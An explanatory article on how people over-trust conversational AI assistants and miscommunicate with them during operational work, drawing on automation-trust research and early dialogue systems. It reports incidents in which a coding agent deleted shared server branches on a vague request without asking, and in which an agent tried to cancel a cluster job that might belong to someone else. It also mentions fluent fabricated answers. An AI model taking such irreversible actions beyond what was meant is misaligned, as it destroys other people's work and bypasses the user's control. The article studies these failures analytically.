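# Over-trust and miscommunication in conversational AI assistants used for operational work

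## What over-trust and miscommunication mean in operational work

A conversational assistant is an AI system that a person instructs and questions in ordinary language, by text or voice. Many people use these assistants to write or look things up. Some also use them for operational work, which changes a real system or process, such as a database, a production line or a flight, or directly decides such a change. In this work, over-trust means that a person relies on the assistant more than its reliability warrants. Miscommunication means that the person and the assistant interpret the same instruction differently and the difference goes unnoticed.

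An incident with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, shows how the two problems can occur together. A user asked it to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a software project; programmers keep copies on their own machines, and the team shares a set on a server. Claude Code listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts the case from the company's internal incident log, points out that the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

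The miscommunication lies in the instruction. "Old branches" could equally describe the copies on the user's laptop and those on the server, and a user thinking only of the laptop has no reason to add "local". A colleague might have asked which copies the user meant, but the tool went ahead on the wider reading.

Over-trust comes in at the next step, when Claude Code, by default, shows a permission prompt asking the person to approve the action before it runs. The prompt can catch this mistake only if the person reads the command and notices that it refers to the server. Anthropic reports that people accept 93% of these prompts and stop paying close attention as the prompts add up, a decline known as approval fatigue. If the user approves the deletion without reading it, a misunderstanding that was still harmless becomes a loss for the whole team.

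Either failure can occur alone. A person may accept faulty work from an assistant that understood the request, or may catch a misunderstanding in time. An observer can't always tell which failure occurred. Anthropic attributes the branch deletion both to a misinterpreted instruction and to "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. The command on the screen is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Asking what the user meant helps against misinterpretation, while overeagerness calls for firmer limits on what a request authorises.

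### Trust, reliance and shared understanding

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the assistant will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting the assistant's output or letting it act. The distinction comes from research on industrial and aviation automation. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See argued for separating the two because trust is only one influence on what an operator does. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter, and an operator who trusts a machine may lack the time to switch it on.

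Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the assistant's reliability on the task warrants. Over-reliance means accepting output or actions that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting those that are right. Lee and See give examples of both from before chatbots. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation.

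In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) apply the behavioural definition to the large language models behind today's assistants. One of their examples is a programmer who knows enough to spot a security hole in generated code but accepts the code anyway. They stress that over-reliance is usually unintentional, and they also count inappropriate delegation, which is handing over a decision the person should have kept, as over-reliance.

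Inferring over-trust directly from over-reliance is often a mistake. Suppose an assistant gets 99 configuration changes in 100 right, errors do little harm, and checking one change takes an hour. Someone who accepts every change will over-rely once in every hundred, but it is hard to call that person's trust excessive. Another person may trust an assistant far too much and, by luck, accept no wrong outputs for months. A researcher needs to know which outputs were wrong to establish over-reliance, but establishing over-trust also requires a measure of what the person expected and an estimate of how reliable the assistant is on that kind of task.

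Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the assistant's actual reliability, both on average and in each case. A person whose trust is right on average can still miss most errors. Suppose an assistant proposes 100 commands, 90 of which are right, and the person correctly expects nine in ten to be right but cannot tell which. If they accept 90 commands at random, they will, on average, accept nine of the ten wrong commands and reject nine right ones. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is often what matters in operational work, because the person has to know which command to stop at.

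Grounding is the process by which two parties establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. In an aviation read-back, a pilot repeats a clearance to the controller, who can then correct any mistakes. An assistant can similarly check its understanding by asking a clarifying question about what the person wants before it answers or acts.

An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open something on which the right action depends. Every instruction leaves something open, but some omissions are harmless. A request to delete all local branches untouched for a year does not specify the order of deletion, which makes no difference. "Clean up old branches" leaves open which copies, how old, and whether "clean up" means deletion. Anthropic's log contains a second such case. A user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computing cluster. The agent searched the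 cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. The user probably did not think the instruction was vague, because they had only one job in mind.

### Advising and acting

An agent is an assistant that carries out actions with software tools as well as giving advice. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers wrap it in ordinary software, often called a harness. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, credits the harness with much of the difference between a coding agent and the same model in a plain chat window. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, introduces one such agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, which changes software on the user's machine.

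*The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the loop works. The user types an instruction, and the harness builds a prompt around it and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

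In the branch case, one tool call would fetch the list of branches from the server as text, and a later call would delete the matches. By then, the model would already have chosen the server over the laptop. Unless the model asks a question or the harness stops for permission, the user gets no chance to make that choice during the cycle.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that one prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (such as which commands to run). These shares are approximate because a model estimated them from the transcripts. They suggest that misunderstandings can go unnoticed in execution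 decisions. For example, whether to delete from the server or the laptop looks like a detail of execution in the transcript, but to the user's team it is a decision about what to do.

When an assistant only advises, a person has to carry out the advice, and usually makes one decision per answer about whether to rely on it. An engineer who asks how to remove old branches, for example, receives a command as text, can compare it with a manual, and has to type or paste it before anything changes. When an agent carries out the work itself, the person can inspect each action at a permission prompt, often without seeing the plan it belongs to, or review the outcome afterwards, perhaps with the help of a summary from the same model that did the work. Checking afterwards protects the system only if someone can still reverse the action. Edits to files under version control, which keeps earlier versions,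 are easy to review and revert, but a deletion on a shared server or a message sent to a customer may be final.

An assistant that only gives advice is not necessarily safer than one that acts. If an operator enters a wrong temperature setting on an assistant's advice, the effect on the plant is the same as if an agent had entered it. An agent that can only read data can still return a wrong figure, and someone may base a shutdown on it. An agent that can act removes the pause in which a person had to do something. Most organisations seem to want to keep some version of that pause. In a vendor survey from Notion (2026), 10% of those using agents gave them read-only access, 65% let them write data with a human in the loop, and 25% gave them full autonomy.

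### Why a conversation differs from a control panel

A designer gives a control panel a fixed set of switches and readings, with no switch for a function the system lacks. But a text box accepts any request, including those far outside what the system does well. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this generality can foster an illusion of universal competence, in which good answers on one subject hide weakness on another.

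Ordinary language is also ambiguous in ways that a panel's designer would have resolved beforehand. Someone who asks a database for "all applicants who live in California and Arizona" presumably wants people from either state, but a program that interprets "and" strictly will search for people who live in both.

The assistant's answer can also be misunderstood. Suppose a shift supervisor asks for last week's average temperature on a production line. A dashboard calculates the figure from a particular sensor, using a formula that someone has set up and, ideally, tested. A conversational assistant has to choose the sensor, decide when the week began, and decide whether to include the hours when the line was stopped. If it replies with only a number, the supervisor can't see these choices and may have assumed different ones without realizing it. Ibrahim and colleagues add that language models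 can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident wording as facts, and that current models cannot reliably express their own uncertainty. The wording therefore does little to help the reader tell a sound answer from a bad one.

Panels are not safer in general. A dashboard can display a faulty reading with no sign that it is wrong, and the *Royal Majesty* ran aground with no conversational assistant on board. A supervisor can also ask an assistant where a number came from, which a panel does not allow. But the supervisor has to think to ask and be able to judge the reply.

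### How common such use is

In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs and 15% used it daily, according to the Gallup poll covered in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). The most frequent uses were writing, editing and research, and most of the use was not operational work.

Agent use is most visible in software. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Of these, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, and 37% used them daily. Sixty per cent blocked agents from making system changes without approval. Daily use was 38% among respondents in manufacturing and 17% in energy, but these were small groups in a sample drawn largely from people who work in software, so the figures are weak evidence about operators in control rooms.

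Use on live systems is less common. In the larger annual survey, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users worked with coding agents, while 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which real customers depend on. This use is growing, at least among users of one product. In Anthropic's session data, operating software grew from 14% to 21% of sessions in seven months.

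Developers' stated trust in AI output is guarded. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trust it when they can easily verify it, and 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. A survey question about trust cannot show whether the same people verify the output when they are busy, which is a matter of reliance rather than attitude.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two failures, and each suits a different question:

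- Studies of earlier dialogue systems: how did misunderstandings between people and machines arise, and how did people repair them, before language models?
- Measurement research: do questionnaires and behavioural measures capture trust and reliance, and do they agree with each other?
- Tests of the assistants themselves: how often does a model act on an ambiguous instruction without asking, lose the thread of a long conversation, or misreport its own work?
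- Experiments on taking advice: which features of an answer cause people to accept it when it is wrong?
- Experiments on operational tasks: do the same effects appear when people run procedures or supervise an agent?
- Usage records, interviews and observation: what do people approve, check and interrupt in their actual work?
- Incident reports: by what sequence of events has a misunderstanding or an unchecked action led to real damage?
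- Trials of remedies: does a change in design or training reduce over-reliance without making people reject good output?

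## Theory: how trust forms and how shared understanding is built

The theory of over-trust comes mainly from research on people who run plants, ships and aircraft, and the theory of miscommunication comes from research on conversation between people. Almost all of this research is older than today's language models, and some of it applies to conversational assistants better than the rest.

### What trust rests on

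Lee and See distinguish three grounds on which a person can trust a machine: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. An operator might trust a temperature controller because it has held the temperature steady for a year, because she understands its algorithm, or because the manufacturer designed it for this kind of vessel. Trust tends to be robust when it rests on several of these grounds and can be volatile when it rests on only one.

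A new user of a conversational assistant has little basis for trust under any of these headings. The assistant has no track record on the user's own task, few people can follow how a language model arrives at an answer, and "help with whatever you ask" is too broad a purpose to exclude any task. People may trust it anyway. Trust between people often starts from observed behaviour and only later becomes something like faith, but with automation, faith can come first. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See recount, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with a high level of faith in it. A product page for an assistant could plausibly have the same effect.

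Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function, so a user might trust an assistant to write a database query but not to say whether the result is plausible. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's capability changes. A person whose trust has low temporal specificity relies on a system today because of how it performed last month.

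Trust normally seems to lag behind changes in a machine's behaviour. In studies of simulated process control, Lee and Moray found that an equation in which trust adjusts gradually accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. A simplified version is dT/dt = (C − T)/τ, where T is trust, C is the level of trust that the machine's current behaviour supports, and τ is a time constant. After a sudden change, the gap between T and C shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/τ). Suppose an update makes an assistant worse at one kind of task and τ is 20 tasks. The user still has 37% of the excess trust after 20 tasks and about 5% after 60. If one of the early tasks is a deletion, the user will decide whether to rely on the assistant before their trust has fully adjusted.

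The equation also assumes that the person can see how the machine is behaving, but what they see depends partly on how much they rely on it. An operator who never hands control to an automatic pump controller cannot watch it work, so distrust tends to persist. High trust can persist too, because people check a trusted machine less often and so miss some of its faults. Lee and See use this feedback loop to explain why two operators who start with nearly the same trust can end up with one using fully automatic control and the other fully manual control.

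People also differ in how much they trust a system before they have used it. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) draws on a model by Hoff and Bashir that separates three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a fairly stable tendency, which Hoff and Bashir trace to culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as risk, and learned trust comes from dealing with the system. One experiment found that people with a more trusting disposition missed fewer errors. Participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though they say this still needs to be investigated.

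### Why people monitor reliable machines badly

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied many of the terms for what people do with automation. Use means choosing to switch it on or off. Misuse corresponds to over-reliance, and disuse to under-reliance. Abuse means that designers or managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves people with whatever work remains. An example would be a firm that gave one employee ten agents to supervise and counted this as human oversight.

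*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising automation is difficult. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. They also stop monitoring equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers have tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" on a list of commands requires even less attention.

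An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors in less time, the person can't verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and her point would hold even for a perfectly attentive supervisor. Checking also gets harder with time, because people who no longer do the work lose the skill they would need to take over.

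The half-hour limit probably applies less well to agents than the rest does. It comes from studies of displays on which almost nothing changed, whereas a working agent produces a lot of text and commands, very little of which is wrong. The argument about speed and skill applies more directly, because an agent can write a migration script in a minute that its user would need an hour to check.

Researchers call the resulting failures automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that a person believes is reliable. Automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgment, even when contradictory and more accurate information is available. The bias leads to errors of commission, such as applying a configuration change that the system log shows to be wrong, and errors of omission, such as missing a full disk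 because the assistant did not mention it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat the two as overlapping and attention as central to both. Their review found both in novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented the bias.

Workload strongly affects how well people monitor automation. In experiments that Lee and See describe, people who had other tasks to do missed failures of highly reliable automation, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. Researchers found that experienced pilots with other tasks also missed failures, and that the result held when faults were rare. People detected substantially more failures after the automation handed the monitored task back to them for ten minutes.

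Automation bias can also occur without a heavy workload. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier evidence that the bias appears even when people have a single task, and that it grows as the output becomes harder to verify. The bias can be large. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a category that they believed came from a new AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The readers therefore learned to trust a system that then became much less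 reliable without notice. This is a harsher test than most real tools present, but it is close to the case that the lag equation describes.

People can check a machine infrequently without being complacent. Moray pointed out that a monitor who weighs the time and attention that checking takes against the probability of a failure will rarely check a reliable machine, and will sometimes miss a fault. A missed fault alone therefore doesn't establish complacency, just as wrongly accepting one answer doesn't establish over-trust.

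### What language changes

Operators learn to judge a machine's condition from cues. Lee and See quote a plant worker who could tell how a boiler was running from its sound and the colour of the fire. Readers use wording as a similar cue, since people who hesitate or contradict themselves often do not know the answer. A language model's wording stays fluent even when the content is wrong, so the cue is much less useful, but readers still rely on it out of habit. This seems likely to increase automation bias, but the review of clinical reasoning calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

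A single text box also makes functional specificity harder. In Lee and Moray's work, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in other controllers that worked independently of it. The operators could judge each controller separately because the controllers were visibly separate devices. An assistant's user sees no such separation on the screen, which may be why good answers on one subject can hide weakness on another, a risk Ibrahim and colleagues warn about. For the same reason, a single bad answer could lower trust in everything the assistant does.

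People also respond to computers in some of the ways they respond to other people, as Clifford Nass and colleagues showed in a series of experiments. Software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones. Neither phrase indicates whether the advice is good. Lee and See add that people may attribute intentions and motives to automation as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. This matters most when trust is based on purpose, because loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people, while a machine has only its designers' intentions behind it. An assistant's politeness can lead a user to think of it as a helpful colleague and expect it to act like one, for example by stopping before deleting someone else's work.

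Researchers disagree about how far the social account applies. Goroza and colleagues describe a continuing debate between the "computers are social actors" view and the unique-agent hypothesis, which holds that people treat machines as a category of their own. Some evidence favours the unique-agent hypothesis. In a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let participants hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran it in both cases. Participants who thought others would see them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human. This pattern did not appear when they could delegate to the machine. However, the controller in that study did not talk, and the social account relies mainly on conversation.

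### Why people also reject good advice

By contrast, well-known research shows that people can become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model or a human forecaster. Participants who had first watched the model make predictions, including errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

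The two findings can be reconciled, because both can follow from expecting too much of a machine. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it when they found it imperfect. People with this expectation rely on the machine too much until they notice an error, and then see the error as a reason to stop using it. Romeo and Conti likewise trace automation bias and algorithm aversion to users' often unconscious expectations about how AI will perform.

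Self-confidence also affects trust. Operators who trust themselves more than the machine tend to take manual control. In a study of a navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. An experienced database administrator might therefore abandon an assistant after one bad query, while a newcomer might keep accepting its output.

If this reconciliation is right, trust depends heavily on whether people see the errors. Dietvorst's participants received clear feedback on every forecast they watched, but someone who asks an assistant for a plant average often gets none. Without feedback, over-reliance would probably last longer, then turn abruptly into rejection when an error causes visible damage.

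### How two parties establish what was meant

All of this assumes that the assistant's output is either right or wrong. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that trust calibration presupposes a known correct answer, stable preferences and a fixed set of options, and that many real decisions have none of these. Their example is a hiker who follows a correct recommendation of the shortest path and gets hurt in a storm because the path has no shelter. They accept calibration for well-defined problems, and much operational work is well defined. But an underspecified instruction leaves no settled standard for judging the output. For example, nobody can measure how reliably an assistant "cleans up old branches" until someone decides which branches the instruction covers.

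People establish that they have understood each other through a process that Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call grounding. One person presents an utterance, and the contribution is complete only once the listener has given some evidence of understanding it. In one of their examples, a speaker asks, "Do you and your husband have a car?" If the listener replies "have a car?", the speaker knows that the listener has not yet understood the question and can clarify it. A plain "no" would have shown that the listener understood, without any separate check.

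Listeners give this evidence by continuing to pay attention, saying "uh-huh", or taking a next turn that fits. How much evidence the parties need depends on their purpose, so a caller to directory assistance will want the number repeated, while someone gossiping lets a half-heard name pass. The parties also try to keep their joint effort low, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener ask questions, because polishing it alone would take more combined effort than one short exchange.

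The medium affects how much effort each step takes. Face to face, a speaker who sees a puzzled look can stop mid-sentence. In writing, both parties can reread and revise, but they cannot see each other's reactions, and each exchange is slower. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people writing email or letters therefore say more before checking that they have been understood than people who are speaking. Typing an instruction to an assistant is like writing email in this respect, because the user puts the whole job into one message and gets no sign of trouble before sending it.

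An agent may respond to a request by acting instead of replying. A colleague's misunderstanding usually shows first in something they say, and can be corrected in a sentence, but the first evidence that an agent has misunderstood may be that it has deleted code branches. An acknowledgment such as "Sure, I'll clean up the old branches" gives little protection, because it repeats the ambiguous words without showing how the agent interpreted them. Verbatim read-back works in aviation because controllers and pilots have agreed what the words mean, so the main remaining risk is mishearing. An assistant has to read back its interpretation, for instance "I will delete 14 branches from the shared server", so that the user can tell whether it understood.

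### What speakers leave unsaid

Least collaborative effort explains why people leave things out. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners fill them in. He proposed that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating. They expect a speaker to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, to say only what they have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. Listeners use these expectations to work out what the speaker meant beyond the words. If a driver says that the car has run out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, the driver concludes that the garage is probably open and sells petrol, although the passer-by said neither.

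An instruction to an assistant depends on the same kind of inference. A programmer who leaves out "local" expects a cooperative listener to supply it. The inference needs shared background that the assistant may lack, such as who else uses the server or what the user was doing an hour earlier.

The user also draws inferences from the reply. When a cooperative colleague gives a figure without comment, the listener assumes that nothing about it needed mentioning. A supervisor who reads an assistant's answer the same way takes the lack of comment as evidence that the figure was checked, when it may not have been. This misunderstanding leads directly to over-trust.

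The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that such gaps made it a mistake to program machines in ordinary language. In a note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that formal notation is a privilege and that people are wrong to see it as a burden, because a few simple rules determine which formal texts are legitimate and exclude a great deal of nonsense that ordinary language lets through unnoticed. He also doubted that a machine that took instructions in ordinary language would save any labour, since both people and machines would have to do extra work to communicate through such a loosely defined interface. He cited the history of mathematics, which by his account stagnated while it remained verbal and advanced once Vieta, Descartes and others introduced symbols.

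The best reply to Dijkstra's objection is that a conversational assistant still produces the formal text. In the branch incident, the tool issued an exact command, which a user could have read before it ran. The objection also applies better to a single instruction that the machine must take as written than to an exchange in which either side can repair the other's mistakes. And formal languages don't stop people from giving a precise command for the wrong action, such as deleting the wrong directory.

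This reply only partly answers the objection. An exact command reveals a misreading only to someone who can read the command and actually does, and the people who gain most from giving instructions in ordinary language are often the least able to check the translation. For them, misunderstandings have to be repaired in ordinary language too, which usually means the assistant must ask what they meant.

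### When an assistant should ask

Questions take time, so an assistant needs a rule for when to ask them. Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* includes the time and effort of communicating through a given medium in a model of grounding for computers, and a simple rule follows from the same idea. Let *q* be the probability that the assistant's most likely reading of an instruction is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on that reading if it is wrong, and *a* the loss from the time spent asking. Acting at once has an expected loss of *qL*. Asking has a loss of *a*, provided the answer settles the matter. The assistant should therefore ask when *qL* is greater than *a*.

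Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user tells an assistant to delete branches. The assistant's reading of the instruction has a 20% chance of being wrong (q = 0.2), recovering from a mistake would take 300 minutes (L = 300), and answering a clarifying question would take the user one minute (a = 1). Acting at once would lose 0.2 × 300 = 60 minutes on average, compared with one minute for asking. Here, asking saves time on average whenever q exceeds 1/300, so the assistant should be about 99.7% sure of its reading before it acts without asking.

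The rule also shows what the assistant could do instead of asking. If it first makes a backup from which anyone can restore the branches in three minutes, qL falls to 0.6 minutes and it can act. If it can look up who owns a job before cancelling the job, that lowers q without interrupting anyone. Some errors also cause larger losses than others, so the designers of Clarissa, a spoken procedure reader for astronauts, gave different errors different weights.

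In practice, q is the hardest quantity to estimate. An assistant that estimates q at 0.002 when the true value is 0.2 will calculate an expected loss of 0.6 minutes and say nothing. Grice's account suggests that assistants will make this kind of underestimate in exactly the cases that matter, where the user left something out because it seemed obvious and the assistant filled the gap with something that seemed just as likely to be meant.

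The rule also assumes that the user reads the question. Let r be the probability that they do, and suppose a user who doesn't read it clicks "yes" with no effort, so the assistant proceeds on its original interpretation. The question then saves r(qL − a) on average. For a single question, a low r reduces the saving but doesn't change the decision whether to ask, because the saving is still positive as long as qL exceeds a. But r depends on how many questions the assistant has already asked.

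Suppose that on a typical day the assistant meets the branch instruction and 20 minor ambiguities, each with q = 0.2 and L = 10. Each minor ambiguity has an expected loss of two minutes, so under the simple rule the assistant should ask about all 21. If it asks only about the branches, suppose the user reads the question 90% of the time, which saves 0.9 × 59, or about 53 minutes. If it asks about everything, suppose the user ends up reading only 30% of the questions. The branch question then saves about 18 minutes and the other 20 save six in total, for a combined 24. The assistant loses more than half of the benefit by following the simple rule, even though the rule is correct for each question taken separately.

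There is some evidence that people do stop responding. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and blame designers who set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Unnecessary questions can accumulate in the same way. If an assistant misreads 10 instructions in 1,000, asks about nine of those, and also asks about a tenth of the 990 it read correctly, it asks the user 108 questions. Only nine of them, one in twelve, prevent a mistake. The 93% acceptance rate that Anthropic reports for permission prompts is consistent with this kind of fatigue, but we can't calculate r from it, since most of the approved actions may have been fine.

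A better rule counts the attention each question takes from later ones as a drawback of asking it. In the example, the 20 minor questions together save six minutes but lose 35 on the branch question, so the assistant should act on its best guess in all 20 cases and accept an occasional ten-minute repair. To apply this rule, a designer needs to know how quickly people stop reading, which theory does not specify.

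## What earlier dialogue systems showed

People have typed and spoken to computers in ordinary language since the 1960s, and the designers of early programs encountered both over-trust and miscommunication long before language models existed. They tried several of the remedies that the theory suggests, such as reading values back to the user. One team quantified how much worse it is to act on a misheard command than to ignore a valid one. The early programs give no figure for how quickly users stop reading questions.

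### Belief in a program that understood nothing

Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA at MIT in the early 1960s. Many people call it the first chatbot, although according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) he meant it as a platform for research into human-machine conversation. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. In an example from *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), the user typed "It seems that you hate me". The program matched "you" and "me", kept the words between them and replied "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule worked for any other verb. If the program found no keyword, it made an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

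Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum observed that speakers supply the knowledge and insight themselves and then credit their partner with them. People using the script were making the inference Grice described, although the program meant nothing by its words.

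Knowing how the program worked did not necessarily keep people from becoming emotionally involved with it. Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes how his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. In a passage quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), he recalls being startled at how quickly and deeply people became involved.

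*Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) described people explaining away a partner's odd replies, and sometimes thinking more highly of the partner as a result. When the explanations became too elaborate or contradicted each other, people decided that the partner was not so clever after all. Users who rarely see an assistant's errors seem likely to follow a similar pattern, over-relying on it for a long time and then suddenly rejecting it.

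This evidence is anecdotal. Weizenbaum did not report how many people believed that ELIZA understood them, and no practical task depended on its replies. Someone who had asked it to find a file would have seen at once that it did not understand. ELIZA is good evidence that wording alone can create an impression of understanding, but weak evidence that the impression would survive a task whose result people could check.

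### Typed questions about moon rocks

William Woods and colleagues at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman built LUNAR to answer geologists' questions about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 rocks. These questions had answers that could be checked. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, explains that LUNAR analysed each question's grammar, translated the question into a small program, and ran that program on a table of 13,000 chemical analyses. Its dictionary held about 3,500 words.

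At a demonstration in 1971, LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. Clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, caused 12% to fail, and problems in parsing or interpretation caused the other 10%. Counting the clerical failures as successes would raise the score to 90%, but a user would still have had no correct answer to more than one question in five.

These figures cover only questions about the contents of the database, and they leave out comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. Otherwise, people typed their questions without any instructions on phrasing. Restricting the subject matter probably helped a great deal. *Experience with the Evaluation of Natural Language Question Answerers* (Tennant, 1979) tested two question answerers and found that they did not cover the range of concepts users needed and expected. Woods also acknowledges that LUNAR was never put to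 real operational use.

Many of LUNAR's failures were obvious to the user. If a question contained an unknown word, the program named the word and let the user change it. If it knew all the words but could not parse the sentence, it reported only that the parse had failed, which gave the user little help in rephrasing. Woods considered this a serious weakness, but it posed little risk of over-trust because the user had no answer to act on.

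The program might parse a question but still misinterpret it without warning the user. Woods gives an example from an earlier project on airline timetables: "List the departure time from Boston of every TWA flight to Chicago." Read literally, this asks for Boston departure times for all TWA flights to Chicago, including those that never stop in Boston. The traveller means only flights from Boston. Similarly, a geologist might type "All samples contain silicon" to tell LUNAR a fact, but LUNAR would test the claim against the table instead of storing it.

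Even a correct answer could mislead someone who did not know the database's conventions. LUNAR's database recorded aluminium as its oxide, as geologists commonly do. Aluminium makes up about 53% of the oxide by weight, so an outsider who mistook an oxide figure for the metal would overestimate the aluminium almost twofold. LUNAR's intended users were geologists and would probably have known this. When a current assistant opens a plant database to everyone in the company, some users may not know its conventions.

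### A help system that saw very little

LUNAR's users typed everything they wanted to tell it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied a machine that instead had to infer what its users were doing. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of first-time users working with a large photocopier and a computerised help system. Each pair talked as they worked, so the recordings captured what they thought the machine was telling them.

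The help system asked users what job they wanted, chose a plan for it, and displayed the next instruction when the copier detected that a step was complete. The copier could detect only a few events, such as a button press or a change in the position of a cover. Suchman divided her transcripts into columns, putting actions the copier could detect in one and those it could not in another. The undetected actions included much of what a human helper would have noticed, such as a puzzled question or a hand on the wrong part.

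Suchman described two kinds of trouble. In a false alarm, users wrongly took the copier's behaviour as a sign that they had made a mistake. For example, when a person repeats an instruction, it usually implies that the first attempt failed, but the copier might repeat one because there was another page to copy. In a garden path, users did make a mistake, but the copier registered an event that fitted its plan and moved on. The users then took the new instruction as confirmation that they had done the last step correctly.

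Garden paths are more dangerous in operational work because both sides have apparent evidence of understanding and neither has a reason to stop. Coding agents can read far more than the photocopier could, including a project's files and the output of every command, but they similarly can't see what the user has in mind. In the branch incident, the agent could not tell from the list of branches on the server that the user might have been thinking of those on a laptop.

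Suchman's method shows in detail how misunderstandings develop, but a handful of sessions with beginners can't show how often they happen or whether experienced users would have avoided them.

### Clarissa: a narrow system for trained users

Clarissa, a spoken procedure reader developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, could not detect what its users were doing. Its designers partly solved the problem by having astronauts report each step aloud.

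Astronauts on the International Space Station follow long written procedures for tasks such as testing drinking water and maintaining space suits. An astronaut working alone had to keep looking from the equipment to a page or screen, so sometimes a second astronaut read the steps aloud. Aist, Dowding and colleagues, in *Talking through procedures*, hoped a spoken system would free the second astronaut. They also pointed out that long missions involve too many procedures for the crew to train for each in detail, so a crew member might be doing one for the first time. Someone new to a procedure has good reason to rely on the system but knows too little to easily notice its mistakes.

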